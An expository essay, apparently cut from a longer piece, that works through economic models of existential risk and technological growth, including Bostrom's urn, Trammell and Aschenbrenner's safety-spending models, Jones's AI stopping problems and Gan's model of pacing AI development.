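In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

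Suppose 100 balls are left and one of them is black. A civilisation that draws one ball a year will draw the black ball after about 50 years on average, and a civilisation that draws ten a year will draw it after about 5. The faster civilisation ends decades sooner, but both eventually draw the black ball. If a civilisation stops for good after 20 more draws, it has an 80 percent chance of never drawing it.

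Stopping at technology level Â thus changes the upper limit of the integral from infinity to Â, which removes the hazard from every later level. Slowing down leaves the limit at infinity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that with a pure transition hazard, complete stagnation is always the safest path, even when faster progress is safer than slower progress. With ζ = 0.5, for example, cutting the speed to a hundredth multiplies the hazard over any range of technology by ten, while stopping before that range reduces it to zero. This contrast between slowing and stopping arises only over the infinite future. If all discoveries are equally dangerous, the slower civilisation has faced only a tenth as much hazard by any given date, because it has made much less progress.

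Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and by his definition a black ball makes devastation very likely only while policing and global governance remain weak, so the urn does not imply that catastrophe is coming. He also defines devastation to include outcomes well short of permanent ruin, such as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

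His main thought experiment also involves a danger that continues after the draw. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The danger would begin with the discovery and last until people had affordable protection or lost the ability to make the bombs, so it is a state hazard that begins with a transition. A civilisation that stopped all research just after such a discovery would remain in danger, with no prospect of inventing the protection.

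### The safest speed

Andy Fitch, interviewing Toby Ord, described state risks as needing a response "as fast as possible" and transition risks as needing sustainable management. If a single speed of progress determines both hazards, some speed may minimize their total.

Let g be the growth rate of technology, and let one unit of progress be an increase in A by a factor of about 2.7, which takes 1/g years. Suppose the state hazard is h a year and the transition hazard is kg² a year, so that doubling the speed quadruples the transition hazard. The hazard per unit of progress is then

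(h + kg²)/g = h/g + kg.

The first term falls with speed because civilisation spends less time exposed to existing dangers. The second rises because it develops new technology more recklessly. Setting the derivative, −h/g² + k, to zero gives the safest speed:

g* = √(h/k).

With h = 0.0004 and k = 1, numbers chosen only for illustration, the safest speed is 0.02, or 2 percent a year.

| Growth rate g | State hazard per unit, h/g | Transition hazard per unit, kg | Total per unit | Chance of surviving five units |
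|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.654 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.779 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.819 |
| 4% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.779 |
| 8% | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.654 |

At the safest speed of technological progress, the state hazard and the transition hazard are equal. A civilisation should therefore slow down if its transition hazard is the larger of the two and speed up if its state hazard is. Going at half the safest speed is exactly as dangerous as going at twice that speed.

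Even the safest speed of progress is more dangerous over the next few years than stopping. At 2 percent growth the hazard rate is 0.08 percent a year, twice what it would be if progress stopped. Five units of progress take 250 years, with a survival probability of 0.819, compared with 0.905 for 250 years without progress. The extra danger is worthwhile only if progress leads to a much safer level of technology. If h and k never fall, the total hazard is infinite at every speed.

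Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result in the newest version of their paper, released in December 2025. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh dates it 5 January 2026 in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). According to the paper's abstract, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and below that rate there is no tradeoff between consumption and total hazard. In the example, a civilisation that grows at 1 percent could become both richer and safer by growing at 2 percent, but growing faster than that would lower its chance of survival.

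According to passages from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business newsletter's commentary on it, the safest growth rate can be finite when the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each extra simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the one before. The passages add that the safest rate is above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". The formula for g* is consistent with both claims, since g* is positive whenever h is and finite because kg² is convex. If the transition hazard were kg instead, the hazard per unit would be h/g + k, and faster growth would always be safer.

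The safest growth rate can be positive but very close to zero. With k = 1 and a state hazard of one in a billion a year, it is about 0.003 percent a year, and one unit of progress takes over 30,000 years. The claim that the safest rate "may easily be high" therefore depends on the relative size of the two hazards, and also on how convex the transition hazard is. For a transition hazard of kg^ζ, with ζ above 1, slowing down lowers the total only if the transition hazard multiplied by ζ − 1 is larger than the state hazard. With ζ = 1.1, the transition hazard would have to be more than ten times as large as the state hazard.

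2PM takes the paper to mean that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, but the passages it quotes don't support that. They are consistent with a finite safest speed, in which case any civilisation moving faster would be safer if it slowed down.

### If protection takes time

All these results assume that a faster civilisation brings its protections forward along with its dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves on a calendar of its own. The hazard rate is the technology level A multiplied by a factor x, which stands for policies and tools that make the world safer with time, however fast technology advances:

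δ = Ax, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2).

The hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), where k is the exponent of technology growth, not the transition hazard's coefficient. The total hazard is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With k = 0.5, the total is 2 and the long-run survival probability is 0.135. Raising k to 1.5 reduces that probability to zero. Among paths on which technology does not regress, the safest is k = 0, where technology never advances, the total hazard is 1 and the long-run survival probability is 0.368.

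The earlier argument fails here because the hazard at a given level of technology now depends on when civilisation reaches that level. On the slow path, with k = 0.5, technology reaches A = 10 when 1 + t is 100, and the hazard rate is 0.001. On the fast path, with k = 1.5, it reaches A = 10 when 1 + t is 4.6, and the hazard rate is 0.464. The fast civilisation passes this level about 65 times as quickly, but its hazard rate there is 464 times as high, so the level contributes about seven times as much to the total hazard.

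This is a mathematical form of a common objection to acceleration, that safety work needs time. Governments take years to negotiate treaties, and some tests can't be hurried. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that risk grows when dangerous capability far exceeds defensive capacity, and that private incentives favour capability because its profits go to those who build it while the benefits of defence spread to everyone. On this view, the mix of technologies matters more than the overall speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics by more than speeding or slowing all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that if transformative AI could arrive soon, spending several years developing protective technologies first could be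 quite valuable.

How long to wait depends on the danger in the meantime. Suppose a new technology would add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard if people introduced it today, and would then make civilisation safe for good. Each year of preparation cuts that 0.2 by about 5 percent, while existing dangers carry a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year. After a wait of τ years, the total hazard is

0.001τ + 0.2e^(−0.05τ).

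The first year of waiting saves about 0.01 and costs 0.001. The total is lowest after 46 years, when it is 0.066, and long-run survival is 0.94 instead of 0.82. But if existing dangers carried a hazard of 1 percent a year, even the first year of delay would cost slightly more than it saved. (Gan's 18-month AI scenario involves a similar choice.)

The calculation also assumes that preparation continues during the wait. Halting all research would stop much of the safety work too, so each year of the halt would add 0.001 to the total hazard while barely reducing the 0.2. A delay confined to the dangerous technology is more likely to help, if researchers can make real progress on safety before they have the technology to test their work on.

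## Can spending on safety make the total hazard finite?

A society can reduce the hazard of its technology by banning the most dangerous uses and paying for protection, and it can afford more of both as it grows richer. Long-run survival requires these efforts to outpace the dangers by enough to keep the total hazard finite. Economists have studied when this happens with models in which a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety.

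### Aschenbrenner's first model

In a draft from September 2019, Aschenbrenner wrote the hazard rate as

δ = δ̄C^ε H^(−β).

C is total consumption, δ̄ is a positive constant, and H is the total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection, pollution control and locks that prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Aschenbrenner used totals rather than per-person amounts because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist.

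Using totals creates a scale effect. Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β), a 7 percent increase if ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. Suppose a society always assigns the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, so that C and H grow at the same rate. If ε is below β, the hazard falls exponentially and long-run survival is possible. Catastrophe is certain in the other two cases, because the hazard settles at a positive constant if ε equals β and grows without limit if ε is above β.

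A planner can do better by moving people from consumption to safety as society grows richer, but even this has a limit. Suppose nearly everyone already works on safety, consumption per person is constant, and population grows at n percent a year. The larger scale raises the hazard by (ε − β)n percent a year. A larger population also includes more researchers, so the output of safety goods per person grows by Rn percent a year, where R is the growth in output per person that research delivers for each 1 percent of population growth. This lowers the hazard by βRn percent a year. The hazard keeps rising if the first effect is larger, which means

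ε > (1 + R)β.

Beyond that limit, halting population growth would not help, because safety technology would also stop improving and the hazard would remain at a constant positive level. Cutting consumption exponentially could contain the hazard, but people would eventually become so poor that life would be worse than death.

The table shows whether S(∞) is positive. For a planner, the answer also depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

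| Policy | ε below β | ε between β and (1 + R)β | ε above (1 + R)β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share for safety | positive | zero | zero |
| Planner, γ above 1 | positive | positive | zero |
| Planner, γ at most 1 | positive | zero | zero |

Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for R of 0.5 to 2, which puts the limit between ε = 1.5β and ε = 3β. He thinks ε is probably above β, because the danger seems to have grown over the past century although the share of output spent on safety has apparently not fallen. But he finds no good data on that spending, and he calls the case in which nothing helps "surprisingly possible". His simulation sets ε at 1.33β, a little below the low end of the range for the limit.

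The hazard in Aschenbrenner's simulation rises and then falls, a pattern he compared to the environmental Kuznets curve. Simon Kuznets had proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and later economists applied the idea to pollution. Nancy Stokey showed in 1998 that pollution can follow such a curve if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough. Aschenbrenner's version is now known as the existential risk Kuznets curve.

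### A planner who can hold back consumption

Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced this model with a simpler one, in which technology grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does. The technology level A is the most that people could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume:

C = Ax and δ = δ̄A^α x^β.

The exponents α and β now measure how the hazard responds to technology and to x. The remaining fraction, 1 − x, covers resources spent on safety, such as pandemic detection, and consumption lost because governments ban risky production methods.

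Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes, and that β is above 1, so spending on safety has diminishing returns. With β = 2, for example, cutting x from 1 to 0.9 removes 19 percent of the original hazard, and cutting x from 0.9 to 0.8 removes another 17 percent of the original.

Their third assumption, that β is greater than α, is the most important. Replacing x with C/A gives

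δ = δ̄A^(α−β)C^β.

If β is greater than α, a society can keep consumption constant, put all its gains from new technology into safety, and lower the hazard at the rate (β − α)g. If β is at most α, the hazard can fall to zero only if consumption does too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard such a fall in consumption as another form of civilisation's destruction.

These equations come from their December 2024 draft. The abstract of the December 2025 version still includes the Kuznets curve as one of two ways technological development can indirectly lower risk. The other is faster progress on technological solutions.

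### The turning point

Over a short time Δt, the planner gains welfare of u(Ax)Δt and runs a risk δΔt of losing v, the value of the future. The best x therefore maximises

u(Ax) − δ̄A^α x^β v.

(The current choice of x does not affect v, because v measures what survivors can expect afterwards.) With the utility function introduced earlier, u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), the derivative with respect to x is zero when

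A^(1−γ)x^(−γ) = βδ̄A^α x^(β−1)v.

Multiplying both sides by x turns this first-order condition into

C^(1−γ) = βδv.

If the planner raises consumption by 1 percent, this year's welfare rises by 0.01C^(1−γ). The hazard also rises by β percent, which causes an expected loss of 0.01βδv. The planner raises x until the loss equals the gain, or until x reaches 1.

Early on, the benefit of more consumption is larger than the cost even at x = 1, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly and technology is not yet very dangerous. The planner therefore gives up no consumption, and the hazard grows with technology at the rate αg.

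This phase is temporary when γ is 1 or more. At x = 1, the planner compares A^(1−γ) with βδ̄A^α v. As technology advances, the first term does not grow, but the second does, both because technology becomes more dangerous and because v rises. A more advanced society can match the hazard of a less advanced one while consuming more, so its future is worth more. The two terms become equal at some date t*, and the planner keeps x below 1 from then on.

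After t*, the first-order condition fixes the hazard rate:

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

If γ is above 1, growth in consumption and growth in the value of the future both push the hazard down, so it starts to fall as soon as the planner begins to give up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety "a luxury" because people who already consume enough would rather give some up than risk a valuable future.

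### Why survival depends on γ

Long-run survival also requires the hazard to fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is that S(∞) is positive on the planner's path exactly when γ is greater than 1. This holds for any positive discount rate, except that when γ is below 1 they require a minimum rate to ensure that a best policy exists.

To prove it, we can combine the two expressions for the hazard after t*, which gives

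C^(β+γ−1) = A^(β−α)/(βδ̄v).

Suppose γ is above 1. Welfare per year then never exceeds 1/(γ − 1), so v never exceeds 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). Because v also rises over time, it stays between two positive numbers. Consumption must therefore grow exponentially, in step with A^((β−α)/(β+γ−1)). The hazard is C^(1−γ) divided by βv, so it falls exponentially, and its long-run rate of decline is

(β − α)(γ − 1)g/(β + γ − 1).

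The total hazard is finite and S(∞) is positive.

If γ = 1, the first-order condition becomes δ = 1/(βv). Utility is log C, which cannot exceed log A, and log A grows by g a year. Even with no further hazard and no consumption sacrificed, the future would be worth only (log A)/ρ + g/ρ². So v grows at most linearly with time, and the hazard cannot fall faster than 1/t. The total hazard is therefore infinite, and S(∞) is zero. In the long run, the hazard is approximately ρ/((β − α)gt).

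If γ is below 1, welfare has no ceiling and grows much faster. We can put the first-order condition into the earlier equation for the value of the future, v̇ = (ρ + δ)v − u, and divide by v:

v̇/v = ρ − δ(β + γ − 1)/(1 − γ) + 1/((1 − γ)v).

If the total hazard were finite, the middle term would reduce the growth of v, the value of the future, by only a finite amount over all time. Then v would grow at least as fast as a constant times e^(ρt). But e^(−ρt)v must tend to zero, so the total hazard must be infinite.

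In the long run, v actually grows at the rate (β − α)(1 − γ)g/β, which is below ρ. The last term in the equation vanishes, and the hazard settles at

δ* = (ρ − (β − α)(1 − γ)g/β)(1 − γ)/(β + γ − 1).

The planner tolerates this permanent hazard because, as people get richer, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more grows as fast as the value of the future they put at risk. The planner therefore has no reason to make the world steadily safer.

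The table gives the long-run hazard for ρ = g = 0.02, α = 1 and β = 2.

| γ | Long-run hazard rate | S(∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | falls like 1/t | 0 |
| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% a year | positive |
| 2 | falls by 0.67% a year | positive |

A γ just above 1 helps little in practice. At γ = 1.01, the hazard falls by only about 0.01 percent a year in the long run. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent and falls that slowly would still add 10 to the total, leaving a survival probability of 0.00005.

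Most empirical estimates of γ are above 1, according to both versions of the model. These estimates come from evidence such as asset prices and labour supply, so they describe people at roughly present incomes. The theorem, however, depends on how utility behaves as consumption grows without limit. If γ were 1.5 today but fell below 1 for people a thousand times richer, the planner would choose less safety than long-run survival requires.

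### A simulated path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and the other values used in the table. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is roughly the present. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year in year 75 and peaks at about 0.18 percent near year 100. The probability of surviving from year 75 onwards is about 65 percent.

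Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed the date of the peak rather than forecasting it. To make the curve easy to see, they chose values of δ̄, α and β that put today's hazard near 0.1 percent and start its decline at about year 100.

The long-run decline follows from the formula:

(2 − 1)(1.5 − 1)(0.02)/(2 + 1.5 − 1) = 0.004,

or 0.4 percent a year. At that speed, the hazard takes about 173 years to halve. The planner pays heavily for it. By year 200, people give up more than 70 percent of what they could consume, though they still consume over three times as much as in year 75. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year and consumption by only 0.8 percent.

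The simulated planner sacrifices no consumption for safety before the turning point, and therefore none today. Real societies already make some effort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, and they think the true sacrifice is much larger because regulation also reduces consumption. They show that with a different hazard function, in which the first sacrifices lower the hazard steeply enough, the planner makes small sacrifices from the start, while the hazard is still rising. The long-run results do not change.

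### Faster growth when policy responds

In this model, the planner's choice depends on the current level of technology and on what comes next, not on how society got there. A jump in technology therefore moves society forward along the same hazard curve. Suppose technology in year 75 suddenly reaches the level it would otherwise have reached in year 85, which is 1.22 times as high. Society skips the hazard of those ten years:

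0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05(e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011.

This multiplies the chance of long-run survival by e^0.011, or 1.011, and raises it by about 0.7 percentage points from 65 percent.

Faster growth has another benefit when policy is not fixed. If people expect growth to speed up, the future is worth more to them. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, that expectation justifies larger sacrifices for safety before the extra growth arrives.

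A temporary boost to technology can still be harmful. Before the turning point, 10 percent more technology for one year raises that year's hazard by 10 percent, because the planner is not yet spending anything on safety. After the turning point, the same boost lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, because the richer society spends more on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that permanently raising the level of technology can have an effect on survival comparable to making the planner more patient. Patience has the larger effect in their simulation, where a 1 percent rise in technology eventually lowers the hazard at each date by about 0.2 percent, while cutting the discount rate by 1 percent of its value lowers it by about 0.8 percent. The two effects would be equal at γ = 3.

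All this concerns a state hazard. With a transition hazard, faster progress lowered the total in the absence of policy only if the exponent on speed, ζ, was below 1. When a planner is already making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the right-hand side is 5. Faster development makes each year more dangerous, and the planner responds by cutting x further. (Survival also requires β to be above α + ζ.)

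This result depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring waste water for new pathogens, for example, works equally well however many laboratories are running risky experiments, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula understates the cost of making simultaneous experiments safe, and that the effect of acceleration may well differ in other plausible models.

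If γ is below 1, faster growth can sharply reduce life expectancy. With γ = 0.5 and the other values from the simulation, a society that kept its year 0 technology would face a hazard of 0.024 percent a year and could expect to last about 4,200 years. If it grew instead, its hazard would settle at 0.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 200 years.

### How much can growth slow down?

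Long-run survival does not require exponential growth. Suppose γ is above 1 and technology eventually grows only like t^k, so that its growth rate is k/t. The hazard then falls like

t^(−k(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)).

The total is finite only if the power of t is below −1, which requires

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)).

With the values from the simulation, long-run survival is possible only if k is above 5. Technology growing like t⁶ would meet this condition, and would grow by 6 percent a year in year 100 and by 0.6 percent in year 1,000. Technology growing like t⁴ would also advance for ever, but the hazard would fall too slowly, so catastrophe would be certain.

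The December 2024 draft has α − β instead of β − α in this condition. That would make the threshold −5, so any growth would satisfy the condition. The corrected sign agrees with the rest of the paper, which shows that the hazard falls as technology advances.

### How effective does safety have to be?

In both models, long-run survival without a collapse in consumption is possible only if safety measures are strong enough, regardless of wealth or patience. In the first model, ε must be below (1 + R)β, and in the second, β must be above α.

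Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate β from work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think that spending $400 billion over ten years would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to at most 1.75 percent. This is a relative reduction of at least 5.4 percent, and the spending would cost about 0.064 percent of world consumption. These figures imply β is greater than about 87.

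If β were 87 everywhere, giving up 5 percent of consumption would remove nearly 99 percent of the hazard. More likely, the best measures available today are very cheap and later ones will cost more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the estimate does not show whether β is constant. The long-run result depends on the value of β when society has already given up most of its potential consumption, and no one has evidence about that.

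The result does not depend on this particular formula, though. In an alternative model, every unit of consumption creates some danger, and society can add layers of protection that fail independently of one another. The hazard rate is then

δ = Ax exp(−b(1 − x)/x),

where b measures how reliable each layer is. The hazard eventually falls at the rate (γ − 1)g, which is 1 percent a year with γ = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in the original model. The assumption that layers fail independently does much of the work here. A war or a corrupt government could disable several of them at once.

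If γ is above 1 and the response of the hazard to x stays bounded, long-run survival is possible only if consumption on the planner's path grows faster than t^(1/(γ−1)), which is t² when γ = 1.5. If safety is so difficult that the planner chooses to stop consumption growth, the hazard does not fall to zero and catastrophe is eventually certain.

### If governments undervalue the future

The planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year but otherwise makes no mistakes. Shulman and Thornley argue that real governments do far less about existential risk than even a planner with an ordinary discount rate would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this argument and call for more research on policy failures.

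To test how much such a failure matters, we suppose that governments always act as though the future were worth a tenth of its true value. For simplicity, we hold v constant at 80, which gives a survival probability of 64 percent when governments value the future correctly. When they undervalue it, the turning point comes 77 years later and the hazard peaks at nearly 0.8 percent a year. The hazard then falls by 0.4 percent a year as before, so long-run survival is still possible, but its probability is only about 10 percent.

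If a government never increases its efforts, x, the hazard grows with technology forever and survival is impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology lowers the total state hazard only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the extra safety that wealth would otherwise bring. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how badly governments will fail.

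The model also has only one kind of technology, so acceleration means bringing every invention forward together. Subsidising a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have developed is not acceleration in this sense, and may well raise the total hazard. Aschenbrenner's first model separated consumption technology from safety technology, with a planner dividing scientists between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that faster population growth generally lowered the total hazard in that model too, because society passed through roughly the same stages more quickly. This result again depends on the planner dividing the scientists well.

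### Does danger come from consumption or from technology?

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined Aschenbrenner's first model in a series of online posts, with input from Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, they judge some common objections weak and others strong, and conclude that the paper should not change readers' views much.

The next post, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, asks whether the hazard should depend on what people produce or on what they know how to produce. It partly defends Aschenbrenner's use of production, because ideas in research papers do no direct damage and a civilisation that knew how to build nuclear weapons but never built any would seem quite safe. The post calls this judgement speculative and questions whether a nuclear weapon is much like a consumption good. It also suggests making the hazard depend on how fast technology changes,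 to capture the danger of new discoveries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner address both points in their later paper, where the hazard depends directly on technology and a separate version of the model covers transition hazard. They believe the model also withstands Thorstad's objection that technology, more than consumption, drives the most worrying risks.

Written in terms of consumption, the new hazard is δ̄A^(α−β)C^β. Since β is greater than α, better technology makes the world safer at any given level of consumption. But this change of variables still leaves the assumption that people can buy enough safety by consuming less. That is plausible for a factory that could use a safer but more expensive process, but less so for a military programme that adds little to anyone's consumption, or for a discovery that lets a small group build a cheap weapon.

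### If nobody responds to rising danger

Suppose instead that the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and nobody does anything to reduce it. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount to the hazard rate. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, its logarithm rises by g a year, so

δ(t) = δ₀ + bgt and Λ(t) = δ₀t + bgt²/2,

where δ₀ is today's hazard and b is the effect of log consumption. The cumulative hazard eventually grows like t², and the survival probability vanishes even faster than it would with a constant hazard.

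For illustration, let δ₀ be 0.1 percent a year, b be 0.001 and g be 2 percent. Each doubling of consumption takes about 35 years and adds 0.07 percentage points to the hazard rate. The probability of survival is 82 percent after 100 years and about 0.002 percent after 1,000. Doubling the growth rate makes people richer but lowers the 100-year survival probability to 74 percent.

The logarithmic hazard grows more slowly than the hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which would grow exponentially with technology if their planner never gave up any consumption. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 2 percent a year would leave a 7 percent chance of surviving 200 years, compared with 55 percent under the logarithmic hazard. Long-run survival is still possible in their model because they expect a richer society to spend far more on safety and assume that the spending works.

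## How much hazard is worth accepting over a limited period?

A society that can't rely on safety spending can still keep its total hazard finite by using a dangerous technology for a limited time and then stopping, though deciding when to stop is hard. If the hazard is zero after it stops, the total is whatever built up before then, so some chance of long-run survival remains.

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, compares economic growth to Russian roulette. Almost every new idea makes people richer, but the next one has a small chance of being deadly. Under standard preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption. Each pull of the trigger then puts more at stake and offers less in return, so the best rate of growth can be well below what is feasible, and sometimes zero. (The same mathematics fits a milder danger, in which a bad idea kills a small, predictable share of the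 population.)

### Using AI for a limited time

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 2024, turns the question into a simple stopping problem. Let T now stand for the number of years for which a society uses advanced AI. During that time consumption per person grows at rate g, from C₀ to C₀e^(gT), and the hazard rate is a constant δ. Survivors then stop and consume the same amount for ever, in perfect safety. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so expected welfare is

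W = e^(−δT) × u(C₀e^(gT))/ρ.

Taking logarithms gives −δT + ln u(C₀e^(gT)) − ln ρ. One more year of AI lowers the first term by δ and raises the second by about g × u′(C)C/u(C). The society should continue while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when

u(C)/(u′(C)C) = g/δ.

The left-hand side, ℓ(C), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, a figure he describes as "completely made up". Under these assumptions, the society should stop when ℓ reaches 10.

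The time ℓ takes to reach 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If we set today's consumption to 1, log utility gives ℓ = 6 + log C. Reaching 10 requires log C = 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The probability of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/C, so ℓ = 7C − 1. This reaches 10 when C is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes 4.5 years. The probability of surviving that long is 96 percent.

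| γ | Consumption at the stop, relative to today | Years of AI use | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 98% |

If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. The answer is just as sensitive to the value of life. With log utility and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's starting value of about 4, a society facing the 2 percent hazard should use the AI for ten years and accept an 18 percent chance of catastrophe.

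The formula also has an odd implication under log utility. The best T is 1/δ − 6/g, so the cumulative hazard the society accepts is

δT = 1 − 6δ/g.

A society therefore accepts more total risk from a safer technology, because it keeps using it for longer. It accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe when the hazard is 1.5 percent a year, 33 percent when the hazard is 1 percent, and 61 percent when the hazard is 0.1 percent, since it then continues for 940 years. With γ = 2, the accepted probability never exceeds about 5.4 percent at any hazard rate. This difference matters more than the exact number of years, because only a society with γ above 1 quickly becomes rich enough to find further gambles unattractive.

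The discount rate ρ has no effect on the stopping date. The extra consumption if the society survives and the loss if it doesn't are both permanent, so discounting shrinks them in the same proportion. This assumes that consumption stays constant after the stop. If ordinary growth would continue without AI, a patient society can wait for that growth.

### A single gamble

Jones allows for ordinary growth in a second model, where adopting AI means taking a one-off risk p of extinction, after which the danger is over. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year. With it, growth is 10 percent. The society should adopt AI if (1 − p)W_AI is larger than W₀, its expected welfare without AI, so the highest acceptable risk is

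p* = 1 − W₀/W_AI.

For γ = 2, welfare per person alive today is 7/r − 1/(r + g), where r is the discount rate adjusted for births and deaths. With r = 2 percent, W₀ is 350 − 25 = 325 and W_AI is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, which gives a cut-off of 4.9 percent.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
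| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ = 2, even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1 percent risk. Welfare per year cannot exceed 7 on this scale, and people today already have 6.

The cut-off rises much more if AI also lengthens lives. For γ = 2, halving the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent raises it from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the benefit of longer lives does not shrink as people get richer. If AI does not lengthen lives, greater patience lowers the cut-off towards zero as r falls towards zero, because ordinary growth would eventually bring nearly the same welfare without the gamble. If AI does lengthen lives, greater patience raises the cut-off, which exceeds 90 percent for immediate infinite consumption when the discount rate is low enough to make r almost zero under AI.

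That last figure should worry anyone who wants to use the model for policy, because it depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence and that doing so could justify lower cut-offs. The calculation also holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. Jones responds with an example that fixes the number of births and has no discounting, in which doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

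### Paying to make the gamble smaller

In these models, society can only accept or reject the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much of their income people should spend to reduce a one-off risk at the end of a decade. They should keep spending until the welfare they lose by consuming one dollar less equals the welfare they gain from the expected future life that dollar saves.

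In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only the lives of people already alive. When Jones draws the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges, the best policy averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the draws it is to spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on how well it works, which nobody has measured.

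### Pacing AI development

Time may reduce the risk as well as money. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the hazard, but does not model the delay. Gan does. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Capability F rises from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it outclasses top experts. The hazard rate per month is

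δ = (h(F) + k(F)Ḟ)e^(−Z).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating an AI of capability F, and k(F)Ḟ is the transition hazard of building a stronger one. The stock of safety knowledge, Z, reduces both hazards by the same factor, and raising Z by ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the hazard of every later model.

At full speed, as before, the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes two further judgments from the AI Futures Project: the probability would be about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

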